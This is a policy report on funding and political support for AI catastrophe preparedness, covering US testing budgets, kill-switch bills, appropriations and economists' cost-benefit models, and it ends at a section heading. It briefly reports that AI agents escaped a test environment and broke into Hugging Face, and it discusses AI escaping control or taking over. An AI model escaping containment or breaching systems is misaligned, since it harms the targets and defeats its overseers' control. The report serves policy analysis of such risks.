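# Funding and political support for AI catastrophe preparedness

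## What preparedness is and who pays for it

Preparedness for an AI catastrophe covers measures funded in advance so that, if an AI system causes a disaster or helps someone cause one, the authorities notice early, the damage stays limited and recovery is quick. The disaster might be a large attack that people carry out with AI, or it might come from a system that escapes its developer's control. Governments have so far spent little on such measures, given how grave the warnings have become. On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told it that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026). The US government center that tests these companies' models receives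 $10 million a year (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026), about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The American center is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money.

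### Prevention, preparedness and relief

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without supervision, to break into the networks of fifty hospitals in one night and lock their patient records.

Prevention means measures that make such an attack less likely. Here it would include safeguards that stop the model from helping with break-ins, police work against the group, and repairs to the software flaw that the agent exploits. Preparedness means measures, also paid for beforehand, that detect the catastrophe early, limit its damage or speed recovery. It would include monitoring that spots the intrusion at the third hospital and warns the other forty-seven, networks divided so that one stolen password does not open everything, offline copies of the records, and practice for staff in running an emergency ward on paper. Relief is money spent afterward on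 victims and rebuilding. It would fund compensation for patients, loans to hospitals that could not send bills for a month, and new computers.

Preparedness and prevention sometimes overlap. A hospital that can restore its records by morning has little reason to pay a ransom, so criminals may not bother to attack it, and in that case spending on recovery also prevents attacks. This kind of deterrence works on people who want something from their victims, but it is much less clear whether it would work on an AI system pursuing some goal of its own.

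### The main measures

The earliest form of preparedness is government testing, in which specialists at CAISSI or UK AISI examine an advanced model, ideally before its release, to learn whether it could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. The test prevents harm only if the result changes the release; otherwise it serves to warn defenders. Such testing is voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Sanger and Volz point out in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that open-source models fall outside that review. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would make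 review by the National Security Agency mandatory for the models it covers, though a developer could still deploy a model if the government missed its deadline.

Incident reporting requires developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong, so that other companies can prepare for the same failure. Altman asked the Security Council for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). It is difficult to decide which incidents companies should have to report. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department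 of Homeland Security. But the bill excludes incidents that occur inside structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced might not cover it.

The same bill covers shutdown capability for AI systems, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026) defines as the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down." It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that brought in at least $500 million the year before. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the governor has also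 told state agencies to study a mandatory switch. Two executives at security companies raised practical objections in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centers everywhere, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio worried about the businesses that would lose a model overnight. Wilson's objection applies most to models that anyone can download, and less to those that run only on their developer's servers. Barlet's concern is a reason to plan the shutdown in advance.

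Emergency plans set out who decides what during a crisis, and exercises show whether those plans work. A draft law called the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a developer's work when facing "an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that would be hard to use well without rehearsal. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a group of House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to act as a rapid-response body when systems malfunction. The caucus would work out what happened and inform Congress, but it would not run the response.

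Hardened infrastructure means hospitals, water systems and electric grids that keep working under attack, or fail in small pieces. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps their owners do this. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, including at least $5 million for AI-enabled testing of civilian agencies' defenses. Most of CISA's budget would be necessary even if AI did not exist, so counting all of it as AI preparedness would greatly overstate the total. Biological defenses raise the same accounting problem. Watching wastewater for unfamiliar germs, stockpiling masks and keeping vaccine factories ready would help just as much against a natural pathogen as against one that someone designed with AI.

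Different groups pay for these measures. A law can make developers pay most of the cost of incident reporting and shutdown capability, so the government spends little on them. Hospitals and utilities pay for much of their own security. Government testing, public exercises and most biological defenses need tax money. A voter who wants Congress to require a kill switch at OpenAI therefore may not support spending tax money on preparedness.

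### Why the money is hard to find

Much of preparedness is a public good, meaning that the provider cannot exclude anyone from the benefit and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. If testers discover that a new model can break into a common brand of hospital software, their warning also protects hospitals that did not pay for the test, so each hospital does best by letting the others pay. Taxation solves this problem within a country, but it remains between countries because an American hospital can also benefit from what British testers find.

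The public also can't see when preparedness succeeds. If monitoring confines the attack to three hospitals, it gets a small news story, and nobody can prove that there would have been fifty. People who receive relief, by contrast, know where the money came from, and research on US elections suggests that voters reward relief more readily than preparedness.

Timing also weakens a president's incentive to pay for preparedness. Sanger and Volz reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent, and added that nobody can know whether he is right. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 4 percent in a presidential term. So even on an estimate that most people would find terrifying, a president who pays for preparedness has about a 96 percent chance of leaving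 office without a catastrophe to justify the spending. Smaller disasters are presumably more likely, so the chance that some disaster justifies it is somewhat higher than 4 percent.

Governments sometimes act on risks they consider unlikely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney adopted what became "the 1 percent doctrine", which held that the government had to act on a remote chance of nuclear terrorism because the consequences would be so severe. Those attacks were a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. The Hugging Face breach was a much weaker focusing event, perhaps because it killed nobody. It led to a burst of bills, but CAISSI was still receiving $10 million a year in November.

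Some of the resistance comes from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and many computer scientists think the warnings are overblown. The administration's main stated worry is that restrictions would let China catch up. That is a reason not to slow AI down, but it applies much less to offline backups or a better-staffed testing center, which a country can fund while still developing AI quickly.

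### How a request becomes money

A US federal program needs several decisions before it can spend money. Agencies send their plans to the White House budget office, and the president sends Congress a combined request, which Congress can ignore. An authorization is a law that permits a program and may cap its funding, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money.

CAISSI shows how much authorized and appropriated funding can differ. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know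 how much the center needed. Neither figure would have changed what Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2026, which was up to $10 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in all, about eight thousand times the center's allocation.

Congress has to pass twelve appropriations bills by October 1, when the fiscal year begins, and it often fails. It then passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies open, usually at the previous year's funding levels (Henderson, 2026, *What Is a Continuing Resolution and How Does It Work?*). Fiscal 2027 began this way. By late November 2026, the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none (Akin, 2026, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*), and agencies were running at largely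 fiscal 2026 levels under a resolution due to expire on December 11. CBS News wrote in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* that another stopgap looked inevitable. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected it to last "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

An old agency can manage on last year's budget for a few months, but a small program facing a fast-changing hazard does worse, because the continuing resolution holds it to a sum that Congress chose before the Hugging Face breach. An exception called an anomaly lets a program depart from last year's level. The White House asked for a list of anomalies in late November. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) highlights $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis program, $5 billion for the Golden Dome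 missile defense and over $20 billion for submarines. It mentions no AI preparedness program, though it does not give the whole list.

No one in Congress votes on AI preparedness as a whole. The commerce bill funds CAISI, the homeland security bill funds CISA, and the health bill covers much of the spending on biological defenses.

### What would have to change, and how anyone could know

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. If preparedness is cheap compared with the harm it might limit, the puzzle is what would raise that willingness. Fear, a focusing event, or better information about what the money buys might raise it.

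Other protections might take the place of preparedness. One is deterrence, which discourages a harmful act by threatening punishment or by making the act unlikely to succeed. Another is developer restraint, the voluntary limits that AI companies place on what they train, test or release. Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council that they would slow down if they saw a threat, although ABC News noted that both their companies had released new models in the week before. A voter who believes such promises may see less need for a public program. Economists call it crowding out when support for one measure falls because people think another is already dealing with the problem. Restraint could also increase support, since a company that halts its own work gives the public a reason to think the danger is real.

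Past budgets are relevant to both puzzles because governments have already had to decide how much to spend on preparing for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts while other protections were in place.

No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Cost-benefit estimates show what a measure would be worth if the assumed probabilities are right, but for AI those probabilities are mostly guesses, and the estimates don't show whether anyone will pay for the measure. Theoretical models identify the conditions under which deterrence or restraint should replace preparedness, but don't show that real governments meet them. Election results record choices with consequences, but each vote covers many issues. In one exit poll from the 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities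 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those voters' concerns may have ranged from extinction to electricity bills.

Survey experiments come closest to isolating a cause, since researchers vary one fact at random and compare the answers, but respondents spend no money. Ordinary opinion polls measure views on AI directly, though their results can shift with the wording of the questions. Budget records show what governments gave up, but there are few programs to study and each had many causes. Most of the evidence on actual spending also comes from hazards that had already killed people or were associated with a named enemy, and neither is true of an AI catastrophe so far.

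## Cost-benefit estimates of how much to spend

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they set standards for car brakes or drinking water. Several economists and philosophers have applied the same method to AI catastrophe, and their estimates of how much to spend are very large. Most of the disagreement is about the size of the risk and how much each dollar would reduce it.

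### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would save one of them. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

Agencies estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by watching what they do pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms. US agencies rely mainly on wages, since employers have to pay more for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

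At $10 million per life, the lives of the United States' roughly 340 million people are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $100 million program, which costs 29 cents per person, is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 3 in 100 million, which amounts to saving ten lives on average.

The same calculation works for smaller disasters, where preparedness can help more. A hypothetical attack on hospitals has a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people. If better backups and drills would save 100 of them, they would save ten lives on average, which is worth $100 million at $10 million per life.

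The low threshold is also the weakness of this kind of calculation. Nobody can measure a change of 3 in 100 million, so supporters of almost any program can claim that it delivers one, even if it does nothing. A government can use the calculation to see how little a program needs to accomplish, but not to distinguish good programs from bad ones.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from a 1 percent risk. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove that risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment protects all the remaining years of life, perhaps forty or more, so Jones spreads it over the time before the danger arrives. If the danger arrives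 within ten to twenty years, he suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate.

That would be the right budget only if money could remove the whole risk. To allow for money that works less well, Jones builds a model in which one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. At the best split, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption, which leads to this condition:

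*share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks an effectiveness of at least 0.01 is plausible. He puts the risk at 1 percent and values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives 1.8 percent, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal.

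The full model needs more assumptions. The baseline assumes that half of the risk would remain no matter how much was spent, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. It also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that the person places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

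| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
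| Value of life of $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Halving the risk roughly halves the recommended share. The share also falls if safety work is much less effective than in the baseline, because the money is better used elsewhere, or much more effective, because less money is needed. It drops to zero if the risk or the effectiveness is low enough, and Jones gives the examples of a 0.1 percent risk and of spending that is five times less effective than in the baseline.

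Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs. The optimal amount of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

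These shares look too high given the $10 million per life that they are based on. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value. The gap seems to come from a mismatch of units, because the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the baseline would justify no spending, because even the first 1 percent of a year's GDP, or $850 per person, removes only about $350 worth of risk.

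A larger risk would justify the spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the same $850 would buy about $1,700 worth of safety. The method can therefore support spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but only if one puts the risk well above 1 percent or expects safety work to be more effective than Jones's baseline assumes.

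### The planner in "The Economics of p(doom)"

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures for humanity. In one, people keep control and the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year. In the other, an AI that can do all economically valuable work takes over the important decisions. If its goals match human welfare and continue to do so, growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent a year. If they don't, humanity dies out, either at once or later.

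The planner's choice depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for a serious chance of extinction. The paper describes values above 1 as more realistic. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent (the rate at which benefits count for less with each year of delay), a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for that growth. At 1.5 the limit falls to 0.28 percent, and at 2 to about 0.001 percent.

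Jones found the same pattern in earlier work. But in that analysis, if AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even a very cautious society would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction, because people who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose. Growiec and Prettner leave that benefit out of their main calculations.

They then ask how much the planner would pay to make the boom safe. They set risk aversion at 1, which gives lower answers than the values they prefer. They consider a 1 percent chance of extinction at the takeover and, if humanity survives that, another 1 percent chance fifty years later. In their lowest estimate, which assumes growth of 5 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, the planner would give up about 12 percent of consumption every year to remove both dangers. With the fastest growth and the lowest discount rate, 0.2 percent, the figure is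 over 98 percent.

The 10 percent figure is the most that complete safety could be worth to the planner, who pays for it in every year from the takeover onward. It does not show that a government should spend 10 percent of today's consumption on AI safety, because the planner pays out of the future boom and the calculation does not estimate how much risk a dollar removes. The planner also counts human consumption with no end date, so when the discount rate is low, much of the value belongs to people not yet born. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety research, but this follows only if research can provide a good part of the safety the planner wants.

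### A case that counts only people alive now

Many arguments for preventing extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments don't need this premise. They also think voters would not accept a government that acted fully on it, since it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose its majority.

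Their own argument uses only standard cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war). That gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

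Shulman and Thornley next propose a set of programs that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. That would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 point and save 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. To be cautious, they use the Transportation Department's lowest value of $7 million per life, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and this alone exceeds the cost. With the department's main value per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in catastrophe risk, which they consider more realistic,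 the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

Much of this plan is preparedness, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar germs. Shulman and Thornley's itemized costs total about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. The calculation therefore supports biological defenses that would also help in an AI-assisted attack. It provides much less evidence on whether shutdown drills or a larger testing center would be worth their cost.

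Shulman and Thornley also suggest that the government fund some measures that do little for people alive now but could greatly help future generations, such as well-stocked refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. It would spend only as much on these as citizens want to pay for them as a moral cause. If the average American would give $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. They expect spending far beyond this to add little safety, because the best measures would already have funding and later ones would overlap with them. For example, if safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring would each halve a 1 percent risk, whichever comes first removes half a percentage point and the other removes only a quarter.

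In Jones's model, concern for future people makes a bigger difference. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline spending estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

### Is the risk too speculative to price?

Estimates of the risk differ so much that averaging them would mean little. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to above 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with 0.38 percent for a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.38 percent is about 0.05 percent a decade. Even at twice that level, the best choice in Jones's model is to spend nothing. The estimates can't be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes, because none exists. Shulman and Thornley concede that in one earlier survey, AI researchers'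 answers changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly.

A critic can fairly object that if the risk is a guess, multiplying it by $3.4 quadrillion produces another guess. Jones told Gilson that one need not believe the probability is 90 percent before acting, because 1 percent already justifies large sums. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the risk and ask only how much of it a planner should accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate so long as the true risk exceeds some low value. This is a good reply for cheap programs. Treating the risk as zero is also a guess, and a program that needs to lower the risk by only 3 chances in 100 million can be worth funding even if the estimates are very uncertain. The reply is much weaker for a program that would take several percent of GDP, because the amount worth spending can change from zero to hundreds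 of billions of dollars within the range of estimates that informed people defend.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley can estimate the benefit of preparedness from past events. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, and lowering the annual chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic programs cost. Nobody can make such an estimate for AI yet, except perhaps for kinds of cyberattacks that have already happened. Preparedness against those would be the easiest part of an AI program to justify with evidence from past events.

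### How much safety a dollar buys

There is even less evidence about how well the spending would work than about the size of the risk. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, points out that Jones does not suggest how the government would spend such a large sum. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would remove about 0.005 percentage point of risk. Shulman and Thornley expect the same amount to remove at least 0.1 point, about twenty times as much. The two estimates cover different spending, since Shulman and Thornley would put most of the money into biological defenses, but no measurement supports either estimate.

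To defend their assumption, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that their programs would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. This only restates the assumption in a form that is easier to accept, because one in a thousand sounds like a low bar. Jones instead tries many values and checks how often spending is still worthwhile. This is more informative, although the result depends on the range he chose, and the best amount to spend is zero in a third of the runs, which is a substantial share.

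The programs could also do harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of having increased it, and worried about what spending $100 billion a year would do. In Jones's model, more spending never raises the risk, so the model can't account for this possibility. The worry applies mainly to research that might also make AI more capable. It hardly applies to preparedness measures such as offline hospital records, which is a reason to start with preparedness while the effects of other spending remain unclear.

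### Small risks and extinction

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger, where it may no longer hold. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk can't necessarily afford $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each additional dollar spent reduces well-being more than the last. He also tests values of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, but the result is still an extrapolation. Growiec and Prettner call the use of a standard utility function for extinction "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

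Extinction might also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner note that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to humanity, because when one person dies, others carry on. Shulman and Thornley point out that British and American authorities have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. They would apply the same reasoning to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

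The objection is weaker against Shulman and Thornley's own estimate than against Jones's. A reduction of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 0.0055 points a year, or roughly 1 in 18,000. That is close to the risks economists study, so Shulman and Thornley do not need to assume that the value of life stays constant as the risk grows.

### Competing uses of the money

Shulman and Thornley argue that their program would save American lives more cheaply than many transportation and environmental rules do. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost about $2.2 million per life saved, before discounting. They make this comparison because a program whose benefits exceed its costs may still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

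The spending is harder to justify by the standards used in medicine, where analysts often judge treatments by the cost of one additional year of healthy life. Many in the United States have used a limit of $50,000, but Shulman and Thornley consider that outdated and prefer $100,000. At $100,000, and with their lowest estimate of effectiveness, the benefits come to $412 billion, barely more than the cost of $400 billion. At $50,000, the benefits would be about half the cost, and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass, which is plausible because some are much cheaper than others. A government should therefore compare programs one at a time and first fund those that provide the most protection per dollar. Any deterrence that already works would reduce the benefits of every program, because it leaves less risk to remove.

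### What a society should pay and what voters will support

Cost-benefit analysis combines the value that people place on their own safety with an analyst's estimate of the danger, but voters use their own estimate. Shulman and Thornley's plan would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years, or about $1,200 in total, and on their cautious figures each would get almost $2,000 worth of safety. A voter who thinks the danger is a tenth as large would value the plan at about $200 and could reasonably vote against it, even if they value staying alive exactly as much as Shulman and Thornley assume.

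Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, and takes this as a sign that large sacrifices for safety are normal. He admits that the comparison has many limitations and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. It is also a limited guide to preparedness spending, because people stayed home when the virus was already killing people around them. Their behavior doesn't show whether they would pay higher taxes years before a catastrophe.

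Campaigning for this funding is a public good too, so even people who accept the estimates have little personal reason to do it. Shulman and Thornley add that calls for such programs are unlikely to win much public support while most people know little about the risks. They hope committed advocates can change this by making the danger more vivid.

Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. A favorable analysis can therefore help an agency defend a rule that makes AI developers report incidents. Congress faces no such requirement when it appropriates money, so it can decline to fund a testing center or a vaccine reserve even if the estimated benefits exceed the costs.

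## Models of how deterrence and developer restraint change the case for preparedness

Cost-benefit estimates usually take the danger as given. Voters who think deterrence or developer restraint has already reduced it have a sensible reason to spend less on preparedness, but the strength of that reason depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, as a burglar alarm does, from self-insurance, which lowers its size, as a fire extinguisher does. Market insurance pays compensation after a loss without changing its chance or size. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the distinction to the security of whole countries. For AI, deterrence and developer restraint are forms of self-protection,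 preparedness is mostly self-insurance, and relief works somewhat like market insurance with taxpayers as the insurer.

Self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes when having more of one makes the other less valuable. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance of catching fire each year, and an extinguisher would prevent $20,000 of damage in a fire. The extinguisher is worth $200 a year on average. If the owner replaces the old wiring and the chance of fire drops to 0.25 percent, the extinguisher is worth only $50 a year. New wiring is also worth less to an owner who has an extinguisher, because a fire would do less damage.

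In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, Courbage (2001) restates Ehrlich and Becker's result that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but could be a complement to self-protection, meaning each makes the other more attractive. This can happen when the insurer charges careful customers less, because buying a policy then gives the owner a new reason to fix the wiring. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the policy weakens the owner's reason to be careful.

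### The value of preparedness when something else reduces the risk

A simple formula extends the house example to AI:

*yearly benefit = chance of catastrophe × share not prevented by deterrence or restraint × loss × share of loss that preparedness averts*

Suppose, for illustration, that without deterrence or restraint an AI catastrophe would have a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. A preparedness program that averted 10 percent of the loss would then be worth $2 billion a year. If voters believe that restraint prevents 90 percent of such catastrophes when it actually prevents only half, they will value the program at $200 million a year when it is worth $1 billion.

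A program that costs $500 million a year would then be worth twice its price, but voters would reject it because they overestimate developers' restraint. The program remains worthwhile until other protections stop more than 75 percent of cases. A less expensive program can stop being worthwhile sooner if it averts less of the loss. One that costs $50 million but averts only 0.5 percent is no longer worthwhile once other protections stop half of cases.

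The formula also assumes that the catastrophes restraint fails to stop are about as bad as the ones it stops. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely kinds, one costing $200 billion and the other $1.8 trillion, so the average is still $1 trillion. If restraint stops all of the smaller ones and none of the larger ones, it prevents half of the catastrophes but only a tenth of the expected loss, and the preparedness program is still worth $1.8 billion. A voter would therefore need to know which catastrophes restraint stops, as well as how many.

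### Insurance against failed deterrence

One reason to have both kinds of protection is that deterrence can fail. The formula already includes this possibility, since the program is worth $200 million to a trusting voter only because 10 percent of cases get through. So the argument is a good reply to people who treat 90 percent as 100, but it doesn't justify a $500 million program to someone who accepts the 90 percent figure.

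The case for preparedness is stronger when preparedness takes a long time to build. A voter might think there is a 90 percent chance that deterrence works completely and a 10 percent chance that it doesn't work at all. If the program is worth $2 billion a year when deterrence fails, it is worth $200 million a year on average, but the government might not learn of the failure until the first attack. If it could build a vaccine factory or train emergency staff in a week, it could wait for evidence. Since it can't, it has to pay for some preparedness while deterrence still appears to be working.

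### How preparedness can change the chance of catastrophe

Preparedness can affect whether someone attacks, whereas the extinguisher in the house example has no effect on whether a fire starts. Simple substitution would therefore be a poor guide.

Preparedness may discourage an attack by making success unlikely. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States deter conflict partly by making its AI industry more resilient and by developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the illustrative example, if other protections already stop half of the cases, the expected loss is $10 billion a year without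 the program and $9 billion with it, so the program is worth $1 billion. If the program also persuades a tenth of the remaining attackers to give up, the expected loss falls to $8.1 billion and the program is worth $1.9 billion. Deterrence and preparedness would then overlap less than the formula implies, because preparedness would supply some of the deterrence.

Preparedness might also undermine deterrence by making a conflict look survivable, an objection that Cold War critics raised against fallout shelters. A nuclear model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the logic. A state considering a surprise attack will go ahead only if victory is worth at least

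*V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π*

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the cost of nuclear war, and I is the cost of acting at all. Suppose π is one half, I is negligible and D is $10 trillion. The attack makes sense only if victory is worth at least $10 trillion. If shelters cut the cost of war to $8 trillion, the threshold drops to $8 trillion as well, so somewhat smaller prizes become tempting.

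The same model gives a different result for a race to build AGI. A state that waits is no safer, because its rival may go ahead and cause a disaster that harms both. The harm therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, so the prospect of a larger disaster doesn't discourage a state from deploying its system. This removes the objection to preparedness, because if the prospect of disaster isn't deterring states, reducing the harm can't make them more willing to deploy.

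That depends on the strong assumption that waiting has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows the costs of a race to exceed the benefits of winning it. It also discusses work by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, who describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint as long as it expects the other to comply. In a trust dilemma, fear of disaster helps hold states back, and preparedness could weaken that fear. But it would have to convince a government that it could survive losing a race or losing control of a very powerful AI system, which measures such as offline hospital records are unlikely to do.

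### Moral hazard among developers

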